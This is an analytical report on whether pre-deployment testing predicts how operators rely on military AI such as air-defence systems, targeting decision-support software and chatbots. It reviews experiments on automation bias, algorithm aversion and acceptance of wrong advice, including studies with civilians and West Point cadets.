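# How far pre-deployment testing predicts operator behaviour with military AI in live use

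## What a test of operator reliance has to predict

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks such as identifying aircraft on radar, ranking possible targets or summarising intelligence reports. In many of its uses, a human operator can decide whether to act on the output, and armed forces rely on that operator to catch the software's mistakes. They test these systems before fielding them, sometimes with operators at the controls, and planners treat the results as a forecast of how operators will behave in real operations.

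An operator can fail by following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. In air defence or targeting, either failure can kill people, so a useful test has to predict both.

A test has to predict *reliance*, meaning what the operator does with the system's output. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, and it can differ from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI, explains that people may report high trust in a system because it happens to agree with them, and that people who distrust a system may have to rely on it anyway. A tester can therefore learn little from a crew's questionnaire answers about trust when predicting what the crew will do with a wrong target.

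### Three kinds of system

The oldest of the three is the automated air-defence weapon. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how much each leaves to the crew. In manual identification, the operator studies a radar track (the record of one moving object) and labels it friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an electronic identification query. In automatic identification, the software assigns the label. In semi-automatic engagement, the software identifies threats and the operator orders the weapon to fire. In automatic engagement, the weapon fires on anything that meets set parameters, and the crew can only halt it.

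A crew accepts the machine's judgement by pressing a button in one mode and by doing nothing in automatic mode. With the same opinion of the machine, the crew could accept far more of its errors in automatic mode, simply because they must act before a deadline to reject them.

A *decision-support system* offers information or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. The US military's Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, is an example. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe an illustrative case. Intelligence analysts ask the software to find and rank targets in an area. The software combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a list of targets with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. A targeting analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When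 the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The software offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the target's escape against the added risk to civilians.

An operator who says "yes" at the end of that sequence accepts several pieces of advice at once: that the target is what the software labelled it, that it deserves its rank, and that the harm estimate is sound. Any of these could be wrong on its own. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has shaped the decision before the human reaches it, though they base this on how the systems work, not on measurements of operators. They also note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover decision-support systems.

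An intelligence analyst using a general chatbot, a language model that answers typed questions on almost any subject, gets less structured output. The analyst might ask for a summary of forty intercepted messages, or for a draft paragraph on where an enemy brigade is heading. The chatbot returns prose containing perhaps a dozen claims. The analyst keeps most of them, corrects one and overlooks another that the messages don't support. Because the output contains no alarm or recommended action, a tester first has to decide what counts as a single piece of advice. Checking is also hard because current AI errors are often plausible but false output, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The distinction between general chatbots and targeting software is also becoming less clear. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, Maven reportedly incorporates Claude,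 a general-purpose model from the company Anthropic.

### How reliance goes wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the available evidence. For example, an air-defence crew might accept a display's "hostile" label for a track without looking at a second screen that shows a matching flight plan.

If the crew then fires on what turns out to be a friendly jet, it has made a *commission error*, meaning that it acted on wrong advice from the aid. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues treat the Patriot system's shoot-downs of coalition aircraft in 2003 as an example of this error. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the aid raised no alert. For example, a drone crosses the perimeter of a base in plain view of a camera, but the detection software doesn't flag it and the guard watching the software does nothing.

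*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A targeting analyst who opens the original imagery for one recommendation in fifty, when the software errs on one in ten, is complacent even if every recommendation that day is right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency where manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention, as they do in most command posts.

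The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, the rejection of an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. For example, an analyst who once saw the software mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher might overrule all its later vehicle identifications, even though they are right more often than his own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports this reaction in five civilian experiments. Participants chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

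However, operators sometimes fail to follow correct advice for reasons other than aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its Aegis system had correctly identified as civilian. The 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues describes the crew as rejecting the correct output, while the 2024 brief, which has the same lead author, describes a crew that did not seem to recognise the information at all. These failures need different remedies, but a count of rejected advice would not distinguish between them.

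*Calibrated reliance* is accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A calibrated crew fires on a missile that the software labels hostile but holds fire when the software gives an airliner the same label, because the crew has checked the other evidence. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call inappropriate reliance *misuse* and the rejection of a capable machine *disuse*. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. An operator may partly accept a warning by asking for a second sensor reading, but the simple scheme that follows does not cover such cases.

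### Two rates from one table

Each time an aid gives advice, the advice is right or wrong and the operator accepts or rejects it. A tester can count how often each of these four possible outcomes occurs.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | *a*: right advice used | *b*: right advice wasted |
| **Advice is wrong** | *c*: machine error goes through | *d*: machine error caught |

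The *wrong-advice acceptance rate* is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that operators accept, or *c* / (*c* + *d*). The *right-advice rejection rate* is the share of its correct recommendations that operators reject, or *b* / (*a* + *b*). The table can also cover omission errors if the tester counts the aid's silence as advice that nothing is there, but the tester then needs an independent record of everything the aid missed.

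Many evaluations instead report overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct. When there are only two possible answers, such as hostile or not hostile, this is (*a* + *d*) divided by the total number of cases. In an invented example, three crews each judge the same ten radar tracks, with an aid that is right on eight and wrong on two.

| Crew | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | Wrong-advice acceptance rate | Right-advice rejection rate |
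|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 0% | 25% |
| C | 7 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 50% | 12.5% |

All three crews score 80 per cent. Crew A provides no safeguard, since it agrees with whatever the screen shows. Crew B catches every machine error but also misses two threats or causes two needless delays.

The difference starts to matter when the machine gets worse. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *R* the right-advice rejection rate and *W* the wrong-advice acceptance rate, then

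accuracy = *p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*).

If enemy jamming cuts *p* from 0.8 to 0.5 and each crew keeps its old rates, Crew A's score falls to 50 per cent and Crew C's to about 69 per cent, while Crew B's rises to 87.5 per cent. Their shared score of 80 per cent could not have predicted these differences.

How often an operator agrees with the machine is also a poor guide to joint accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7 per cent of the time and that people follow 66.7 per cent of the time. Joint accuracy is 100 per cent if they override only wrong recommendations, but 33.3 per cent if they override only right ones.

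Real data also show that people can score better overall with an aid while doing badly on the events where it fails. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half the students had a monitoring aid, and they averaged 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the rest. On six events the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, a wrong-advice acceptance rate of about 65 per cent, although they had been told that the aid could err and the other instruments could not. On six further events the aid stayed silent, and the aided group missed 2.44 of them while the unaided group missed 0.18. The aided group still scored higher overall because the aid was right on the other 88 events. The participants were students in a laboratory with nothing at stake,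 so the 65 per cent is not an estimate for soldiers, but the difference between the overall score and the results on these 12 events is real.

In a newer experiment, overall accuracy improved but people also accepted wrong advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right three times in four. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation. Correct decisions rose from 61.8 per cent in the first group to 66.9 in the second, and the right-advice rejection rate fell from about 32 to 23 per cent. The wrong-advice acceptance rate rose from about 56 to 65 per cent. Across the experiment's four conditions, that last change was too small to distinguish from chance, so it is only a warning.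 Still, a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would pick the more detailed display without seeing that it might lead people to accept more wrong advice.

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 16 measured decision accuracy, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that evaluators should examine responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

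The rates can include agreement that the AI did not cause. An operator who had already wrongly decided that a track was hostile would have agreed with a wrong label anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore treats reliance as undefined when the human and AI recommend the same thing, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. That isolates the AI's influence, but the operator must answer before seeing the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this two-step procedure. A missile crew with seconds to act does not work like that, and asking it to do so in a test would change the behaviour being studied. The rates over all wrong and all right advice are cruder but closer to what a commander needs to know.

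### Tests, exercises and war

Engineers use developmental testing during design to find faults and check the system against its specifications. They may run much of it on recorded data with no operator present. In operational testing, typical users operate the system before full fielding, under conditions meant to resemble combat. The Pentagon's test manuals treat the two separately. Exercises are mainly for training units and rehearsing plans. They can reveal how crews use a system, but the system may give no wrong advice for crews to accept unless someone plants a *seeded error*, a deliberate machine mistake used to see whether operators catch it.

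*Predictive validity* is how well a test result forecasts behaviour measured later in real use. The idea comes from psychological testing, where an entrance exam for pilots has predictive validity if the candidates who score well go on to fly well. Suppose crews accept 10 per cent of wrong identifications in an operational test and 30 per cent in war. The test failed to forecast how often crews would accept errors, but it may still have forecast how the crews would rank against each other. It would then help in choosing crews but mislead anyone deciding whether the system was safe to field.

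Realism does not guarantee predictive validity. A desk simulation may predict operators' later behaviour better than a test with live aircraft, and only a comparison with that behaviour can show whether it does. Most laboratory work is even further from live military use. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers.

Discussions of military AI often run together three questions that need different evidence.

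Whether the software works depends on its own error rate, which testers can measure without an operator. Software that labels 98 of 100 recorded radar tracks correctly works by that measure.

How well a crew performs with the machine also depends on how often it rejects correct labels and how often it accepts wrong ones. If the machine labels 98 of 100 tracks correctly, a crew that rejects a tenth of the correct labels and accepts both wrong ones gets about 88 tracks right, ten fewer than the machine alone. Testers can measure both rates before fielding, provided they use real operators and include enough machine errors.

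The question is whether the crew will behave the same way in war as in the test. Pre-war results alone cannot answer it, because they must be compared with behaviour that has not yet happened. That comparison needs the same rates from live operations, which requires a record of which advice was right, including advice that led to no incident. An accident investigation usually supplies one case for cell *c* of the table, but seldom the number of wrong recommendations that other crews caught. Without that number, analysts cannot calculate a rate to compare with the test.

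## How people come to rely on an automated aid

An operator's two rates change as the operator uses the aid. An analyst may reject half of an aid's advice in the first week and accept nearly all of it by the tenth, because each recommendation changes what the analyst expects of the next. Few experiments on this have used soldiers. Most of the evidence comes from civilian laboratories, where students, doctors and paid online participants worked with aids that researchers had set up to fail occasionally.

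### Expectations and early successes

People form an opinion of an aid before it has advised them on anything, based on what they hear from instructors, the manufacturer's claims and other software they have used. In the flying experiment by Skitka, students followed many of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they estimated that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They followed about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, and 23 per cent of the students followed all six.

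Students' answers to a questionnaire after the flights suggest why. Students followed more wrong instructions if they felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map, with a correlation of 0.66 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). They also missed more of the events that the aid did not report. Because they answered after the flights, they may have been describing a habit rather than its cause. Still, this account fits the results better than blind faith in the aid does, since a student can believe that the aid errs one time in five and still leave the gauges to it while he steers.

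Early successes make that division of labour look safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To create a record of early success, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

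Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop those suggestions caused. Measuring that would have required a second group that saw a wrong suggestion at the start. But the experiment does show that even specialists can rely very heavily on a system after ten cases with it.

Experience helped these readers, but Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced professional pilots were more prone to omission errors, possibly because senior pilots have spent thousands of hours with automation that was right, while senior radiologists have mostly read images unaided. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found both complacency and automation bias in novices and experts alike. Testing with experienced crews is therefore not necessarily the conservative choice.

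### Why checking declines

Checking an automated aid takes time, so operators with other work to do will check less when nothing seems to be going wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

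After about 20 minutes, participants using the system with constant reliability had become much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Those using the system with variable reliability kept catching them, presumably because they kept checking after its periods of poor performance. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures efficiently with either system. The decline seems to have resulted from the combination of constant reliability and competing tasks.

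Workload alone doesn't determine whether operators over-rely on an automated aid. Lyell and Coiera (2016), in the review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, noted that automation bias also occurs in single tasks, and pointed to how hard the aid's output is to verify. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later experiment, reports both omission and commission errors, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed how often participants made them. Workload may matter mainly when it draws the operator's eyes away from the evidence, which a complicated prescription doesn't necessarily do. "High workload" is therefore too vague a description of a test condition, because answering a radio while a track crosses the screen could affect checking quite differently from judging a more difficult track.

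The same experiment is a reminder of why people rely on aids at all: correct alerts reduced prescribing errors dramatically.

Operators who stop checking an automated aid also become worse at checking it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory paper on air defence, describes how automation turns an operator into a supervisor of the machine. Operators in this role often lose *situational awareness*, their grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. A crew member who has followed an aircraft's track for ten minutes knows that it took off from a civilian airport, while one who looks up only when the label changes to "hostile" has to work that out in seconds.

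### Why a better aid's errors can slip through

The decline in checking also reinforces itself, because operators rarely discover errors in advice they haven't checked. Suppose an aid errs on a share *e* of its recommendations, and the operator checks a random share *v* of them and spots every error in those checked. The operator's wrong-advice acceptance rate is then 1 − *v*. Of all recommendations, a share *e*(1 − *v*) are wrong but accepted, and the operator discovers errors in a share *ev*.

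In this invented example, an operator checks half the output of an older aid, which errs one time in ten. With a newer aid that errs one time in fifty, the same operator relaxes and checks a tenth of its output.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Errors by the aid | Errors caught | Errors let through | Wrong-advice acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older aid, half checked | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
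| Newer aid, a tenth checked | 20 | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| Newer aid under jamming, a tenth checked | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90% |

The newer aid is an improvement because fewer errors get through in total, but the operator is much less likely to catch each error that remains. About ten in every 500 recommendations are wrong, and the operator now discovers only one of them on average. The operator has about a 37 per cent chance of discovering none in 500, so the aid looks close to perfect to them. If jamming then pushes its error rate back up to one in ten and the operator's habit doesn't change, more errors get through than with the old aid.

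Checking less is sensible when an aid errs less, so it isn't always complacency. Checking one item in ten may be fine for a list of trucks to photograph but is hard to defend for a list of aircraft to shoot down. Testers would have to measure how steeply their own operators' checking falls as accuracy rises. The example also overstates how well operators catch errors, because people often miss a rare error even when they are looking for it.

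### After the first visible failure

At some point the aid makes a mistake that the operator can't overlook. It would then be useful for the operator to go back to checking the aid's output, particularly in cases that resemble the failure. But some people become less willing to use the aid at all, as participants did in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

Suppose an analyst works with an aid that is right 98 per cent of the time. The analyst rejects 2 per cent of its correct labels and accepts 90 per cent of its wrong ones, so by the accuracy formula given earlier, about 96 per cent of the analyst's decisions are correct. After an embarrassing mistake, the analyst becomes suspicious and then catches every wrong label, but also rejects a fifth of the correct ones. Accuracy falls to about 80 per cent. A commander who counted only the aid's errors that the analyst accepted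 would think the analyst had improved.

Which path an operator takes depends partly on which errors the operator finds out about. If the software raises a false alarm, the crew runs for shelter, nothing arrives, and everybody knows the software was wrong. But nobody may ever find out that it missed a drone that photographed the base and flew home. An aid whose errors are mostly unnoticed misses could therefore earn a much better reputation than one that mostly raises false alarms, even if their error rates are the same.

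It is less clear how long aversion lasts, and those experiments do not show that operators would keep refusing to use a system. Participants only had to choose between a model and a human, whereas an operator decides again with every alert, often has orders to use the system, and may gradually return to using it after a quiet week.

### Chatbots and plausible wrong answers

Language models add a difficulty because they can give wrong answers in fluent prose, with reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites, without giving figures, a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias when using a language model.

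Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, report three experiments in the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They used seven reasoning puzzles in which an appealing wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

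Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. GPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less here than in a test of the model's own mistakes, because the researchers planted the errors.

The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot. The rest opened it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they rejected 7.3 per cent of its correct answers (the right-advice rejection rate) and followed 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones (the wrong-advice acceptance rate). People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77 per cent against 65), and their confidence did not fall reliably when more of its answers were wrong.

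Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80 per cent figure doesn't fully establish surrender, because the planted error was the answer people tend to reach by themselves. The group without a chatbot got 54 per cent of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who had one would have been wrong anyway, and the chatbot's answer simply matched their own.

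Comparing correct answers gives a better idea of the harm. Participants solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles without a chatbot and 31.5 per cent with a chatbot that was wrong on the puzzle, including puzzles where they did not open it. If the whole drop of 14.3 points came from the puzzles where they did open it, the wrong answer lowered their success rate on those puzzles by about 27 points. That is a large effect, but much smaller than "four out of five people surrender" suggests.

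The experiment also shows that the two-by-two table of advice leaves out cases where people never ask for it. Participants left the chatbot closed on about 46 per cent of the puzzles for which it had the right answer, and the 7.3 per cent figure doesn't include those cases. This hardly matters for an alarm that sounds by itself, but an analyst who distrusts a chatbot can stop asking it questions. A tester who records only how analysts respond to answers will miss that aversion.

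### The thirty-second limit

Gupta (2026) cited the second experiment in an opinion article about military AI in the Stanford Daily, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*. He claimed that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would follow a chatbot's wrong answer rather than reject it. He used this to argue that human approval of AI-suggested targets may mean little under time pressure.

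The paper's experiment had 485 participants, 228 of whom had a 30-second countdown on each puzzle. The time limit did not make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Among those who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, 74.6 per cent followed it without the countdown and 72.3 per cent with it.

The tripling appears in a separate analysis that pooled the three experiments and sorted these cases by outcome. The no-limit figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the changes that Shaw and Nave report.

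| After consulting a chatbot that was wrong | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted its wrong answer | about 76% | about 80% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | about 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong | about 6% | 13.8% |

The odds ratio of 3.19 compares only the top two rows. It leaves out the people who rejected the chatbot's answer but failed to find the right one, whose share more than doubled. Most of the "tripling" therefore reflects people who rejected the chatbot's answer but ran out of time to find a better one. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 (almost no effect) to 9.88 (a nearly tenfold increase in the odds).

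In a puzzle, people score zero whether they accept wrong advice (a surrender) or reject it but fail to find the right answer (a failed override). In air defence, that difference can decide whether an aircraft is shot down. If the software labels an airliner hostile and the operator rejects the label but can't work out what the aircraft is, the operator has still not fired on it. This experiment doesn't show that haste makes people accept more wrong advice, though Gupta's worry about haste may well be justified.

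The time limit did hurt performance in other ways. Each participant had to solve one puzzle, placed at random among the others, without the chatbot. With the limit, 32.6 per cent got it right, against 46.9 per cent with unlimited time. People with the limit also followed fewer of the chatbot's correct answers (67.4 per cent, against 80.3 per cent), although there was no reliable evidence that it changed how well they told good advice from bad. Part of this could be due to the set-up, since participants had only 30 seconds to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer. A label on a radar screen is already there, so a short deadline might push a crew towards accepting it. Finding out whether it does would require a test with that display and that deadline.

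### Feedback, training and explanations

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether rewards and immediate feedback would help people judge when to follow a chatbot. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 20 per cent in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92.2 per cent against 87.6). Improvement on both measures is rare in this literature.

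It is also some evidence against the idea that people inevitably turn against an aid when they see it make errors. These people saw the chatbot fail repeatedly and became choosier without rejecting it entirely, at least when they opened it. However, they still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. Because the money and feedback came together, nobody can say which made them choosier. If it was mostly the feedback, the remedy will be hard to copy in war, because an analyst who approves a target may not learn for weeks, if ever, whether the software identified the building correctly.

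Training is easier to provide. In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students through a shorter version of the flying task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and told another that they must. She also told a third group that they must check, and taught them about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them.

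The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the group ordered to check followed 3.31, and the group taught about the bias followed 2.59. Only the lesson about the bias made a statistically reliable difference. It cut the share of wrong instructions that people followed from about 64 to 43 per cent, which is a substantial improvement but still makes the lesson a poor safeguard.

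Nothing that Skitka tried reduced omission errors. This may be because the operator has an occasion to remember the lesson when the aid gives a wrong instruction, but not when it gives none. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction had no effect on either type of error. Adding a second crew member had no effect either, although each co-pilot was also responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Armed forces often rely on a second person to catch what the first misses, so this result should worry them more than the failure of the screen prompt.

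*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* draws the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". But her students flew minutes after their lesson, whereas a soldier may use an aid months after training, so an annual briefing on automation bias should probably be credited with a much smaller drop than the 21 points she found.

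Explanations meant to reveal an aid's reasoning can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, because an explanation is also an argument for accepting the advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people accepted wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation, but the increase could have been due to chance. Across the three Wharton experiments, people adopted about 73 per cent of the wrong answers they received. Every wrong answer came with a rationale, so the effect of the rationales is unknown.

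An explanation's usefulness probably depends on whether it makes the aid's answer easier to check. If the aid says "Hostile, because it has not answered the identification query", the operator can confirm that in a second from one item on the display. "Hostile, because its behaviour matches known threat patterns" sounds just as informed but gives the operator nothing to look up. Shaw and Nave suggest using confidence scores, uncertainty indicators and transparent explanations to prompt more careful thought, but their experiments tested none of them.

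### One point on a moving curve

Operators' reliance on an aid depends on their experience with it, so a test measures reliance only at one point in that experience. Two crews with identical training could take the same test on the same day and score very differently if one had gone three months without noticing an error and the other had seen the software mislabel a friendly helicopter the afternoon before. Both results would be accurate, but each would be a forecast only for the crew tested.

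Participants in the laboratory experiments used the aids only very briefly. Shaw and Nave's participants used their chatbot for seven puzzles, and Skitka's students had ten minutes of practice and about an hour of flying. In the 1993 experiment, the crucial difference took some 20 minutes to appear, so a ten-minute test would have found no harm from steady automation. No one has run such an experiment over a period of months, and it isn't obvious how an operator's error rates would change over that time. A long period without obvious failures should increase wrong-advice acceptance, while one notorious failure could increase right-advice rejection overnight.

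The order of events within a test matters for the same reason. If a crew catches a seeded error in the first hour, it will probably check harder for the rest of the day, and its average for the day will suggest more care than it would take after a month without incident. If the first error comes on the last afternoon, the crew has had time to relax, so the tester gets a measurement closer to routine use, but only one. Varying when the first error appears from crew to crew would at least show how much the timing matters.

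A tester can record how long each operator has used the aid and how many of its errors they have noticed, then test the same people again later. To forecast behaviour in the third month of a deployment, the tester needs crews who have used the aid for about three months, or at least two tests far enough apart to show which way their behaviour is changing.

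## Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Researchers have run only a few experiments on how military participants rely on automated advice, and the results seem to conflict. American cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of a similar age. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from a machine, and Australian cadets decided much the same way whether an AI's labels were right, wrong or missing. Yet when civilians took part in simulated drone strikes with a robot adviser, they changed most of the answers that its advice contradicted. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared and whether participants could check the advice.

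### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The civilian baseline comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. Participants first had five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit. They then judged ten aircraft, with 10 seconds for each of the easier ones and 7 for each of the harder ones, where less of the aircraft was visible.

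After giving a first answer, a participant usually received advice from a supposed team member and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong regardless of how they described its source.

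People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the tasks where they received advice. They switched most often when the advice came from an extensively tested human. When the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained person.

Switching also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least had a predicted 20 per cent chance of switching their answer on an AI's advice. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn read the peak as automation bias and the fall as better judgement. However, the measure counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a low rate can also mean that people ignored good advice.

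The public also did badly at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking another opinion, so much of this switching may have been reasonable.

Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that they tested only one military task and that future work should include people who work in national security. Their next experiment suggested that the choice of participants matters, although they had expected it to matter little because they saw no reason why the public would identify aircraft differently from the personnel who do it for a living.

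### How often cadets followed wrong advice

For the 2026 paper, Kahn, Horowitz and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians.

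The cadets switched less often and followed wrong advice less often. The size of these differences is harder to determine because the paper gives several rates with different denominators.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets | Apparent denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched after advice, in the summary tables | 23% | 14% | All tasks with advice |
| Switched after advice, in the text | 11.6% | 6.5% | See below |
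| Followed wrong AI advice, by simple count | 9.0% | 3.9% | All easy tasks with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, by statistical model | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easy tasks with wrong AI advice |

The first two rows should describe the same behaviour. In the text, civilians switched at a rate of 12.1 per cent for AI advice and 11.1 per cent for human advice, which add up to the 23 per cent in the summary table. This suggests that the researchers divided the switches for each source by all the tasks with advice, instead of only the tasks with advice from that source. If so, the rates in the text are about half the true ones. The cadets' figures fit less well, since 6.5 and 6.1 per cent add up to 12.6, not 14. The comparison between the groups still holds, because the same error would have halved both groups' rates.

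The third row also understates the danger of wrong advice, because its denominator includes tasks on which the advice was right. The fourth row leaves out those tasks and is the better guide. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder tasks from both rows because the pictures in these tasks hid one of the identifying features, so participants could not verify the advice by looking.

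The 8.3 per cent figure covers only cadets who changed to the wrong answer. It is not quite their rate of accepting wrong advice, because it leaves out those who had already made the same mistake and kept their answer when the aid agreed. It also understates how readily people gave up a right answer, because only those who started with one could do so. If participants did as well on these tasks as on the practice ones, wrong advice led the cadets to give up about 11 per cent of their right answers and the civilians about 35 per cent.

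That is a large difference in the cadets' favour, although it rests on only 20 occasions when a cadet followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but concede they can't prove this. The cadets' greater skill is another plausible explanation, because people who can see that an aircraft is friendly have less use for advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but these come from just five friend-or-enemy choices, which are a crude measure of skill. The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and they received a little course credit.

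Attitudes to AI explain little of the difference. On a scale of trust in AI from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, and a person's score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. From the questionnaire alone, a commander would have expected the two groups to behave alike.

The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was common in both groups, at 45.1 per cent for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets. These figures probably don't measure aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted a participant as averse if the advice was right and the participant did not switch to it. But the analysis covered 516 tasks for the cadets, about the number expected if it included every easy task with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", received the advice "enemy" and kept the answer would then count as averse.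 The paper therefore gives no usable figure for how often people rejected right advice, and its conclusion that they did so more often than they accepted wrong advice is not well supported.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say their measure can't separate distrust of the aid from participants' confidence in their own answers, and that the experiment could not test for omission errors. They call for similar work with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces.

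### When people hear that the aid has been tested

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Half the time, they heard that it had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and otherwise that it was still in testing. By the paper's method of counting, the switching rate was 8.5 per cent for the tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for the one still in testing. The true rates may be about 17 and 9 per cent, for the reason given above, but the ratio between them is similar.

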